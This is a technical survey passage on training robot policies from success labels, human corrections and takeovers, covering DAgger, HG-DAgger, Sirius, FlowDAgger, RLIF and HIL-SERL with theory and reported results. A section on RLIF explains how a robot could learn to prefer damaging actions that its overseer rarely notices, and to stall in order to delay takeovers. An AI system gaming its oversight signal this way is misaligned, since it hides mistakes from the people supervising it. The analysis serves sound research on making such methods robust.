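The factor κ measures how little a label can reveal. It is the largest value of 1/μ′(z), where μ′ is the slope of the logistic function, and it works out as

κ = e^B + 2 + e^(−B)

Chatterji and colleagues use the slightly smaller figure e^B.

| B | Possible chances of success | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 27% to 73% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 5% to 95% | 22 |
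| 5 | 0.7% to 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 0.005% to 99.995% | 22,000 |

Suppose a better grip adds 0.2 to the log-odds of success. A robot that used to succeed half the time now succeeds 55% of the time, and a few hundred attempts will show the difference. A robot that used to succeed 95.3% of the time now succeeds 96.1% of the time, and measuring its log-odds equally well takes about five and a half times as many attempts, because the number needed is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A robot that nearly always fails also needs many more attempts, for the same reason.

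The robot with two options at each of 20 steps fits the logistic model only with a very large B. If it succeeds 95% of the time with all 20 choices right and 5% of the time with only 19 right, each right choice adds about 6 to the log-odds. An attempt with no right choices then has log-odds of about −117, and κ exceeds 10⁵⁰.

How much κ matters also depends on the goal. If a customer only counts deliveries, failing to distinguish a grip that works 95% of the time from one that works 96% of the time does little harm. The harm is serious when almost everything fails and the robot has to find the rare behaviour that works.

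### Planning when only success counts

Step 4 of the algorithm involves a difficult calculation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action depends only on the present state, but when the goal is a high chance of success under the logistic model, it can also depend on what has already happened.

Suppose that near the end of an attempt the robot can choose a safe move, which adds 1 to the log-odds of success, or a gamble, which adds or subtracts 3 with equal chances. If the log-odds are 0, the safe move gives a 73% chance of success and the gamble 50%. If the attempt has gone badly and the log-odds are −4, the safe move gives 5% and the gamble 13%. The robot should therefore gamble only when it is behind, even if the scene it sees is the same either way.

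The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so searching all policies that depend on history becomes impractical. Chatterji and colleagues give a tractable algorithm for features that are summed over the steps of an episode, provided that the robot can explore every direction in the feature space. The algorithm uses some episodes only for exploration, and its regret grows with N^(2/3) instead of √N, so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes instead of four.

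### Comparing with step rewards

Chatterji and colleagues compare their result with a standard bound of √(HSAN) for learners that receive a reward at every step. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because papers scale rewards differently. A success label gives a reward of at most 1 per episode, while papers on step rewards often allow up to 1 per step, or H per episode, which can make regret H times as large for the same behaviour.

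*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the minimum regret for step rewards as √(H²SAT), where T is the total number of steps. With T = HN this equals H√(HSAN), and dividing by H gives √(HSAN), the figure that Chatterji and colleagues quote. But this minimum is for problems in which the same action can have different effects at different steps. Chatterji and colleagues' model keeps the effects fixed, and the standard bound that Efroni and colleagues quote for that case is √(SAN) after rescaling. The first term of Theorem 3.2 is larger than this stricter benchmark by a factor of H√(H+S), or about 220 in the toy problem.

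### Splitting the episode

A person could also give a few labels per episode, such as one each for reaching, gripping and carrying the mug. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses episodes split into m equal segments, each with its own judgement. In the yes-or-no version, every step has a hidden reward between −r and r, and the sum over a segment gives the log-odds of a "yes". The learner tries to maximise the hidden reward rather than the number of yeses, which makes planning easy again.

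Their regret bound contains the factor exp(Hr/2m), where m is the number of labels per episode, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of almost this size. With the values used in their experiments, H = 100 and r = 0.5, the factor is 7 × 10¹⁰ with one label per episode, 12 with ten and 3.5 with twenty. In a simulation with nine states, regret over 30,000 episodes fell steeply as the number of labels per episode rose.

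Splitting a total score into scores for parts of an episode barely helps the learner estimate the value of the whole episode. The learner gets more scores, but each covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel. Someone who gives honest totals can therefore wait until the end of a long packing task, but anyone giving yes-or-no answers should consider answering for each item.

The exponential growth in the number of labels needed depends on the assumption that hidden rewards add up over a long segment until the label is almost certain. If a robot's attempts succeed about half the time, their labels are informative however long the attempts last.

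In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend both results to large state spaces in which known features determine the rewards and transitions. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode after seeing it. Their bound is best for equal segments, and choosing cuts to suit the features improves it only by logarithmic factors. Since this is an upper bound, well-placed cuts could still help in practice.

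### Scores with several levels

Another option is to keep one judgement per episode but allow more answers, such as a mark from 0 to 5. Six levels can carry up to 2.6 bits, against one bit for yes or no. They also give partial credit, so a robot that reached the mug and dropped it gets a better mark than one that never found it. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, replace the logistic function with its version for K levels, the softmax:

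P(score = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ))

Each level has its own weights wᵢ. The algorithm estimates them, adds an optimism bonus to the expected score and plans accordingly. Unlike Chatterji and colleagues, Elahi and colleagues assume that the learner already knows where every action leads.

Regret again grows with √N, apart from logarithms, but the guarantee pays a high price for the extra levels. Its main term is proportional to

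K e^(4B) / (ηλ), with η = e^(−4B)/2

The factor K is reasonable, since scores now run up to K − 1. Substituting η turns the exponential part into 2e^(8B), which is about 5 × 10¹⁰ at B = 3. The corresponding factor for yes-or-no labels, √κ, is 4.7. The difference is probably this large because the proof is loose, since an extra level should not make feedback less informative.

The factor λ measures how well the attempts so far cover the possible weights, and Elahi and colleagues assume that it stays above zero. With K separate weight lists, it is always zero, because adding the same list to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so no data can determine the weights. The usual remedy is to fix one list at zero, but the constants in the theorem would then need a new derivation.

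The experiment tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent had to collect three coins, avoid a danger square and reach a goal within 50 moves. Software generated the scores, using either four levels or six. In both cases the agent learned a good policy over 6,000 episodes, though it learned more slowly when more of the scores were replaced with random ones. The experiment used a bonus of 10/√n after n episodes instead of the theoretical bonus, which would have been very large. It did not include a yes-or-no learner, so it does not measure how much the extra levels help.

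### What the assumptions exclude

Efroni et al., Chatterji et al. and Elahi et al. all assume a finite number of states. Elahi et al.'s bound does not depend on that number, because their learner starts with a correct model of where every action leads. The other two bounds grow with the number of states and become useless when it is large. Even a 100-pixel black-and-white camera image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values.

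*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction. The number of episodes its algorithm needs depends on coverability, which is low if one fixed mixture of situations covers everything that any policy might encounter. When coverability is low and the learner's family of value functions is rich enough, learning from episode scores requires only about H times as many episodes as the comparable guarantee for step rewards. The algorithm must solve a difficult optimisation problem each round, though the problem is simpler if actions have predictable effects. The paper also gives an example in which the simpler approach of fitting a reward model first and then planning with it can leave the learner stuck forever.

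They also show that without low coverability, learning from episode scores can take far more episodes than learning from per-step rewards, even when episodes are short. In a two-step task with d features and known transitions, a learner given the reward for each step needs about d² episodes to reach a given accuracy. A learner given only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

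Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcome labels is no harder than learning from step labels, up to a factor polynomial in the episode length, if the stored data cover enough situations. They suggest that any larger gap in practice comes from the algorithms. Robot systems usually try to close this gap by training a critic that uses success labels to estimate the value of each step.

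A second strong assumption is that the relevant features are known. Elahi and colleagues' features include whether the agent picked up each coin and whether it stands on the goal, so the learner only has to work out how much each one matters. For the mug robot, someone would have to list in advance everything that could affect success, including the glass.

Both yes-or-no and multi-level models also require a labeller whose standards never change. The weights w are fixed, so two labels for identical attempts can differ only by chance. But the trainers in the dog experiments praised or scolded the same step depending on what the dog had done before, and a customer might likewise start to count a slow delivery as a failure once the robot has become faster. Asking "Did the mug arrive?" leaves less room for standards to shift than asking "Was that good?"

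### Teaching less with each label

All these learners start from nothing, so the label has to teach them both how to act and what the person wants. Pretraining can teach them how to act. *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with people who steer a simulated robot arm by looking at things. A webcam records the user's eyes, software guesses what the user wants the arm to do, and the user presses a button at the end of each episode to mark it as a success or failure.

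In the first phase, the arm practises without a user on many tasks, such as pressing different light switches, with rewards that programmers wrote. The resulting policy takes a three-number code that selects the behaviour. In the second phase, the system learns only to translate 128 measurements of the user's gaze into such a code.

ASHA also gets more out of each label. When the user reports a success, the final scene shows which switch they wanted. The pretrained policy can then compute the right action for every step of that episode, and the system trains the gaze translator to produce those actions rather than copy the original ones, which may have included detours. After a failure, the system assumes that the user keeps trying the same task until it works. The eventual success then shows what they wanted in the failed attempts too, so the system corrects those in the same way, and one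 button press yields a target action for every step of several episodes.

Twelve people each completed 50 episodes of a task in about 11 minutes. The baseline was an interface that learned from the users' gaze as they watched six or eight videos of the arm, and then stayed fixed. ASHA started from the same point and outperformed it after about 20 episodes. Most participants had a higher success rate with ASHA, and the difference was statistically significant both for pressing switches and for reaching bottles on a shelf. ASHA also adapted when the researchers added a switch that the initial training had not covered.

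Chen, Gao and colleagues used simulated users to find out which parts of the method mattered.

| Version | Success, switches | Success, bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Full ASHA | 83% | 79% |
| Without learning from failures | 54% | 55% |
| No adaptation after calibration | 50% | 53% |
| Random behaviour code | 19% | 44% |
| Standard reinforcement learning from scratch | 0% | 0% |

These averages cover 100 episodes, far too few for a learner that starts from scratch. ASHA could already reach every switch and bottle, so it only had to infer which of a few the user meant. Even so, learning from successes alone improved little on the calibrated interface, and most of the improvement came from reinterpreting failures.

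The approach needs pretraining tasks that cover what users will want, each with its own programmed reward, so it moves some of the work from users to engineers. It also needs a way to infer the user's goal from the final scene, which is easy for a light switch but harder for a tidy kitchen. If a user gives up on one switch and turns to another, the system will learn the wrong meaning for every glance in the failed attempts.

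## Corrections as examples to imitate

A correction gives the robot an action to copy, which a success label does not. Suppose the robot veers towards the coffee table, and the customer takes the controls and steers it clear. The recording then pairs a state that the policy handled badly with an action that got the robot out of it. Corrections are valuable mostly because they cover these states, which ordinary demonstrations leave out.

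### How small errors compound

A cloned policy that drifts a few centimetres off the demonstrated path is more likely to get its next action wrong. That mistake takes the robot further from the demonstrations, where the policy makes mistakes even more often.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound for this compounding error. Let T be the number of steps in an episode and ε the policy's average error rate in the states the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, the cloned policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to εT². With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this is 100, so the bound allows the policy to incur the maximum cost at every step.

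A policy that is right 99% of the time can do so badly because ε is an average over the episode. A policy that always errs on the first of 100 steps, and matches the expert everywhere else on the expert's path, has an error rate of 0.01. If it can't recover from that first error, it loses all 100 steps. A policy with the same error rate, whose errors are just as irreparable but spread evenly over the episode, loses about 37 steps on average.

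The bound is much better if the policy has an error rate of 0.01 in the states that it reaches itself. Its extra cost is then at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Here εT is 1, so the policy makes about one mistake per episode and its extra cost is at most u. If the expert needs five steps to undo a mistake, the extra cost is at most five steps. If the mistake smashes the mug, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

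### DAgger

To get a low error rate in its own states, a policy has to train on them. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), arranges this as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy runs, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
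4. The program adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the program can also use the expert's action instead of the policy's with probability β at each time step, lowering β each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

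Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the steering labels, about 1,000 per lap. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, where a planning program served as the expert, the player trained by cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. The player trained with DAgger reached such positions in its own runs and learned to get out of them.

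The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which need not be the last. It also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally do not have. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of agile drone flight, shows that progress can stall. With a supervisor in place and an expert flying part of the time, success rose from 73.6% in the first round to 94.0% in the third. Flying alone, the policy trained on one round completed 38 of 180 test missions (21%), which was better than cloning. The policy trained on two rounds completed 13%, and the third-round versions completed 11% to 16%. Most of the solo flights ended in a crash. A policy can therefore have a high success rate with a person on hand and still be far from ready to work alone.

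### Ways to manage without the expert's return

Later work weakened the case that cloning must fail on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the log π(a|s) objective, where one policy serves every time step and the expert always acts the same way in the same state. It proves that the number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, instead of its square. Under these conditions, asking the expert for labels during the robot's own runs cannot improve the guarantee without further assumptions about the policies.

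The proof requires that some policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly. This is doubtful for a robot whose cameras miss things the person can see. Foster and colleagues themselves expect that interaction helps in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

Most large robot policies predict actions in chunks, which also reduces compounding error. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 simulated tasks and found that a policy can do as well by choosing one action at a time, if it bases each action on what the robot observed several steps earlier.

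Another option is to add random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes. The recordings then include small slips and the expert's recovery from them. In the paper's theoretical setting, this removes the need to consult the expert again. But noise only produces slips close to the demonstrated path, so it would not have revealed that the mug robot fails when the mug is glass.

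### Taking over instead of labelling

DAgger's third step is hard for people. Someone who labels a moving car's states by turning a steering wheel gets no response from the car if the policy is driving. If control switches back and forth at random, the wheel works only some of the time. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that drivers experience this as a lag and change their behaviour, for example by overcorrecting, which spoils the labels. In their own DAgger runs, β, the probability that the driver's commands took effect, started at 0.85 and fell by 15% per round, reaching 0.44 in the fifth. They suspect that this is why DAgger's performance in simulation became unstable in the later rounds. Labelling recordings afterwards avoids the lag, but the person still has to name an exact steering angle without feeling the car respond.

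Kelly and colleagues' alternative, human-gated DAgger, leaves the policy in control until the person sees it entering an unsafe state. The person then takes over completely, drives back to safety and returns control to the policy. The program records the person's actions only during these recoveries, adds them to the dataset and retrains the policy.

DAgger labels every state in the policy's runs, including the many the policy handles well and the one where it first goes wrong. HG-DAgger has labels only from the takeover onwards, so it collects better examples of recovery but none of how to avoid the trouble that led to the takeover.

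Kelly and colleagues tested the methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled actions, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to establish a difference. HG-DAgger also did best in simulated tests on eight obstacle layouts.

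Both algorithms assume that the expert's actions are near-optimal. DAgger's bound limits how much worse the policy can be than the expert, so if the expert wastes 20 steps per episode, the policy can waste them too and still meet the bound. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, point out that people are rarely optimal, especially when they operate a robot remotely. *ROVE* warns that a humanoid robot can learn its operator's hesitations and mistakes by imitation.

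### Sirius: weighting actions by when they happened

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does by itself, though much of it is good. Sirius, a system by Liu and colleagues, keeps this data and uses the human interventions to sort it. A person takes over whenever the robot needs help, so every attempt succeeds. Sirius trains each new policy by weighted behaviour cloning, weighting each action by which of four classes it belongs to: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's actions just before an intervention, and its other actions.

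The weight of each class is the share that Liu and colleagues want it to have in training, divided by its actual share of the data. They give interventions half of the training weight, leave demonstrations at their true share, and set the actions just before a takeover to zero. The robot's other actions get what remains. In a made-up dataset, the weights would be:

| Class | Share of data | Share in training | Weight per action |
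|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, otherwise | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |

The robot's actions just before a takeover get zero weight because the person stepped in when the robot was making a mistake or about to make one, and copying those actions would reinforce it. Liu and colleagues' operator took about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, to react, so they drop the last 15 actions before each takeover. The policy did worse when they treated these actions like any other robot data. It also did worse when interventions had much more or much less than half of the total weight.

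The experiments with Sirius used one robot arm on four tasks. In simulation, the arm fitted a nut over a column and hung a wrench on a hook. In the laboratory, it pushed two gears onto shafts and packed a coffee pod into a drawer. Each task began with 30 to 80 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of deployment and retraining. A round ended when the number of intervention actions reached a third of the number of demonstration actions.

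After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks with the policy acting alone. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The operator also had to intervene less in each round. One of the weaker methods in the comparison was an offline reinforcement learning method that estimated the value of actions from the same data. Because the operator rescued every attempt, the data contained no failed episodes, which made it hard for the method to learn which actions were bad.

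Each real-robot result comes from only one training run and 32 attempts, and a single operator handled each task. Someone slower or more cautious would take over at different moments, so a window of 15 actions might not suit them.

### Correcting a large pretrained policy

Takeovers have since become a common way to refine VLAs. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses HG-DAgger to improve a clothes-folding policy. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) give corrections extra weight when training a robot arm and hand, and report success rates 25% higher on average than after fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. *Training in Deployment* (2026) sends the robot an updated policy between episodes of the same session, so it improves sooner.

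But retraining a VLA on a few corrections takes a lot of computing power and can erase other skills. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of skills by adapting a VLA to a simulated hammering task and then testing it on five other tasks it could already do.

| Method | Hammering | Average of the five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40% | 96% |
| Retraining all weights on 50 demonstrations | 80% | 2% |
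| DAgger, training a small set of added weights | 68% | 30% |
| DAgger, adding a learned correction to each action | 56% | 69% |
| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% |

Murray and colleagues' FlowDAgger changes the VLA's random input and leaves its weights fixed. Many VLAs generate an action by starting from random noise w and moving it in about ten small steps towards a sensible action for the scene. The scene and the noise fully determine the action, so when a person supplies a correction, FlowDAgger works out which noise would have made the VLA produce it.

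To do this, they run the steps backwards. Each forward step is

x′ = x + Δt · v(x)

where the network supplies the velocity v. (It also depends on the scene and the step number.) Recovering x from x′ requires v(x), and x is the unknown. They therefore guess that x equals x′, compute x′ − Δt · v(x) and use the result as the next guess. Take Δt = 0.1, v(x) = 2x and x′ = 1.2, for which the right answer is x = 1. The first pass gives 0.96, the second 1.008, and the fifth 0.9999. Accuracy matters, since with only one pass per step the adapted policy did worse on an assembly task than the original VLA, at 59% against 64%. With five passes it reached 87%.

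A small second network then learns to predict the right noise from the robot's observations. Half of its training examples are corrections, and the other half come from the robot's own successful runs, to preserve behavior that already works.

On 12 simulated tasks, with 50 extra episodes each, average success rose from 53% to 78%, compared with 71% for retraining all the weights on demonstrations. Murray and colleagues also tried eight tasks on real robots, using 5 to 20 episodes with interventions for each. Average success rose from 48% to 77%, compared with 65% for retraining. Success at packing a toolbox improved the most, from 13% to 80% after ten episodes, while success at inserting a plug rose only from 60% to 72% after twenty.

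The VLA can still only produce actions that some noise input would generate. If a correction is far from all of those actions, FlowDAgger finds the nearest one, which may not be good enough. FlowDAgger also doesn't fully preserve old skills. The 88% average in the table includes a pushing task that fell from 96% to 56%.

### Keeping the reason for a correction

FlowDAgger still learns which action to take in which state. If the customer steers a mug around the handle of a coffee machine, the exact movement is useless once the machine is moved, but the reason for it still applies. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) ask the person for both a correction and a description such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate".

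A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, picks out the relevant objects and turns the description into a short program that computes a cost:

cost = gate × (correction term + λ · task term)

The gate is 1 when the advice applies, for instance while the robot is placing the mug, and 0 otherwise. The correction term might measure how far the mug tilts, and the task term keeps the robot from avoiding tilt by doing nothing useful. The system then checks the program against the recordings, and the model revises it if the tilt doesn't score worse just before the takeover than during the correction. OopsieRecover uses the moments before a takeover as examples of what to avoid, whereas Sirius discards them.

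During deployment, the system tracks the objects in three dimensions and intervenes when the gated correction term passes a threshold taken from the moments before past takeovers. The unchanged VLA proposes several action chunks. The system predicts where each would move the objects and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

On three real tasks, with a handful of corrections each, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, against 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it succeeded in 84% of new arrangements after eight corrections, while a VLA fine-tuned on corrections, as in HG-DAgger, succeeded in 28%. The paper gives the number of corrections used for fine-tuning as eight in one place and 24 in another, but the gap is large either way. In simulation, fine-tuning helped when the scene was the same as during the correction, but not when objects had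 moved.

Bahety and colleagues also used a single correction to teach the robot not to hit the machine's steam handle. When they deliberately steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, the system prevented the collision every time. The test did not measure how often the system would interfere when nothing was wrong.

OopsieRecover also needs less from the person than imitation does, since the correction only has to improve on the robot's earlier behavior in the respect the person named. But the person's reason must concern positions and shapes. The program cannot represent force, so it can't use a reason like "Grip the glass more gently." And if none of the VLA's proposals is good, choosing the best of them won't help.

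### The driver who brakes too late

Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. HG-DAgger would record the braking as the correct action, which it may well be at that point, but a policy that copies it learns to drive up to obstacles and brake at the last moment. The car's mistake came earlier, when it should have slowed down or changed lanes, and the driver demonstrated neither.

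Sirius would handle this only partly. It would drop the last two seconds before the braking, so the policy would not copy them. But if the car should have slowed down ten seconds earlier, the first eight of those seconds would stay in the dataset as ordinary robot driving. Dropping actions also does not show the policy what to do instead. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the driver's decision to intervene as a penalty and use reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids it.

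## Using interventions to estimate which actions are good

Penalising the takeover instead of copying the braking makes sense if people can detect a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. Luo and colleagues, who call their method RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback), think this is true of many tasks.

### A penalty for every takeover

RLIF works in rounds:

1. The policy acts while a person watches. The person can take over at any time and later hand control back.
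2. If the person takes over at step t, the program gives the transition from step t − 1 a reward of −1. Where there is no takeover, the reward is 0.
3. All transitions, including the person's, go into one replay buffer, which starts with a few demonstrations.
4. An off-policy algorithm trains a critic and a policy on the whole buffer.

The critic assigns a discounted penalty to earlier mistakes. Luo and colleagues run their physical robot at ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99. With those settings, the action just before the driver brakes is worth −1, and an action ten seconds earlier that made the braking inevitable is worth −0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −0.37. Changing lanes at that earlier point avoids the takeover and is worth 0, so the policy can learn to change lanes even though the driver never demonstrated it.

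For their simulations, Luo and colleagues needed a model of when people step in. They assume that

P(takeover) = β if Q(s, person's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here Q is the value the person assigns to each action, δ is their tolerance, and β is a number near 1, such as 0.95. Suppose the robot is about to reach for the mug from above, which is worth 0.4, and the person would reach from the side, which is worth 0.8. With δ = 0.1, the person takes over with probability 0.95. If the robot's reach were worth 0.75, the probability would be only 0.05. Even then, the person would interrupt a faultless policy at least once in 92% of 50-step episodes. These false alarms do little harm in this model because they are equally likely for all acceptable actions, while bad actions are penalized 19 times as often.

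Like the model, the theory separates how well people judge from how well they act. Luo and colleagues bound how far RLIF's final policy can fall short of the best possible one. The bound is a term that grows with δ plus the smaller of two gaps: the shortfall of the person's own performance, and the shortfall of the policy they have in mind when they judge. The matching bound for DAgger contains only the first gap, so a clumsy operator with good judgement weakens DAgger's guarantee but not RLIF's. Unlike the formula above, the proof assumes that the person also steps in when the robot falls short of an action they could recognise but not perform. A smaller upper bound also does not prove that RLIF does better in every case.

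The simulated tests used a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a robot hand that turns a pen. Scores for the pen task are success rates, and a score of 100 on the other tasks matches the level of a reference expert.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | Best DAgger variant | RLIF with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 79 | 43 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 60 | 34 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 29 | 28 |
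| Walker | 110 | 109 | 113 | 107 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 70 | 76 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 20 | 19 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 87 | 94 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 43 | 104 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 25 | 75 |

Luo and colleagues report that RLIF is on average two to three times as good as the best DAgger variants, and the nine ratios in the table average about 2.3. The advantage comes mostly from the weaker supervisors. RLIF scores 2.2 to 5.1 times as high with the worst supervisors, but the two approaches are close with the best ones, where a DAgger variant is slightly ahead on the walker.

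However, RLIF also learned from expert data, since its buffer started with 10 or 50 expert trajectories whatever the level of the supervisor. Cloning the hopper trajectories alone gave a score of 65, well above what any DAgger variant reached with the two weaker supervisors, so imitation learning did worse with poor corrections than with none.

### Do takeovers track bad behaviour?

RLIF's premise is that people tend to step in when the robot is acting badly. The last column of the table shows the results when takeovers are random, so their timing carries no information. On the pen task, the average score fell from 78 to 35, as the premise predicts. On the hopper, it fell only from 109 to 91, still far above the best DAgger variant's 51, so most of RLIF's lead there did not depend on when the supervisor stepped in. The expert trajectories probably account for much of that lead.

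Luo and colleagues also varied how well the supervisor judged when to step in on the walker, and in this test that mattered more than how well the supervisor could walk. With a supervisor whose own score was only 20, RLIF reached 103 when the supervisor judged well, 67 with middling judgement and 34 with poor judgement. With a supervisor who walked expertly but judged poorly, RLIF averaged 79, and results varied enormously between runs.

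With a real operator and a physical arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of clearance. After 20 minutes, including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success. However, the operator was an expert user who was told to step in when the policy seemed to be doing poorly.

Other teams give their operators different instructions. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that frequent help made learning less efficient, so they gave operators a procedure to limit it. The operator completes the first three to five episodes entirely by hand. After that, when the robot first makes a severe error, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out. The operator steps in early on the next attempt only if the robot has made the same severe error twice in the same place.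 Under RLIF's reward, the first two severe errors would score 0, the same as perfect behaviour. A takeover is evidence of a mistake only if operators take over in response to mistakes, so an algorithm designed for one procedure may misjudge actions recorded under another.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

RLIF gives the same reward to a good action and to a bad one that the person misses. Suppose the robot can put the mug down in two ways. The first is safe but looks alarming, so the person interrupts it 10% of the time, for an average reward of −0.1. The second scratches the table half the time, but the person notices and interrupts only one scratch in ten, for an average of −0.05. With RLIF, the robot would learn to prefer the second way. More data would not help, because the second way does lead to fewer interruptions.

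Discounting also encourages the robot to delay takeovers. At γ = 0.99, a takeover 300 steps away lowers the return by only 0.05. And because no part of the reward depends on delivering the mug, a robot that stalls avoids a penalty until the person gets impatient and takes over.

These problems may not have appeared in the physical experiments, because episodes lasted at most five seconds and an operator watched each one. The risk is greater in a home, where the robot works for hours and its owner watches only occasionally. A separate check of the outcome would catch some of the missed mistakes, but only those that affect what it measures.

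### HIL-SERL: takeovers as data, success as reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, base the reward on the outcome and do not penalize takeovers. To set up their system, HIL-SERL, an operator spends about five minutes recording some 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier trained on these examples then gives a reward of 1 when it detects success in the camera images.

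The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer. During training the robot practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or reaches a state it cannot recover from. The operator's actions go into both the demonstration buffer and a general buffer, while the robot's actions go only into the general one. Each training batch draws half of its transitions from each buffer, so if the operator controls a tenth of the steps, human actions make up 55% of what the algorithm trains on. The critic estimates each action's value from what followed it. The policy then moves towards actions with high estimated value, whoever first tried them, instead of simply copying the operator.

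HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all 12 tasks, compared with an average of 49.7% for policies cloned from a similar amount of human data. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks. Learning to insert a memory card took 1.5 hours, and the cloned policy succeeded at it 29% of the time. Learning to fit a timing belt over two pulleys took six hours, and the cloned policy succeeded 2% of the time. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the cloned policies. In several tasks the robot started with the part already in its gripper, which removed much of the searching.

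The operator's help can also distort the value estimates. Suppose the robot pushes the mug to the edge of the table, and the operator catches it and completes the delivery. The reward for success then propagates back through the rescue to the push. In principle, the critic should evaluate what the robot would have done next instead of what the operator did. Early in training, its estimates hardly distinguish the two, so it may overvalue the push. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn that long interventions that end in success inflate the value estimates and make training unstable. They advise operators to give specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

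The classifier is another weak point. Zhao, Jin and colleagues found that even a classifier with 95% precision before training made many errors once the robot encountered new situations. Their operator uses a foot pedal to correct the classifier's outputs during training, and the system retrains the classifier on the corrected labels.

### ICoPro: a few corrections and a reward that is only roughly right

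A correct success signal is not always available. Programmers often have a proxy reward, which captures part of what they want and gets the rest wrong. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine such a reward with corrections that may also be wrong, on the theory that the two will usually fail in different situations. Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three phases:

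1. The agent acts, and a person looks at short recorded segments. In each segment the person can pick one step and name a better action, or leave the segment alone.
2. The program adjusts the critic until its top-rated action matches the person's choice in a set proportion of the labelled states.
3. The critic trains on the proxy reward, while an extra loss keeps it from forgetting the corrections. In unlabelled states, the program treats the top choice of an earlier copy of the critic as a provisional label, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

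The loss for a corrected action a* is

max over a of [Q(s,a) + C(a)] − Q(s,a*)

where C(a) is 0 for a* and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose the critic rates left at 2.0 and right at 2.5, the margin is 0.5, and the person chose left. The loss is (2.5 + 0.5) − 2.0 = 1.0, and it reaches zero once left leads by 0.5. The correction therefore fixes only the order of the actions, and the proxy reward supplies information about how much each is worth.

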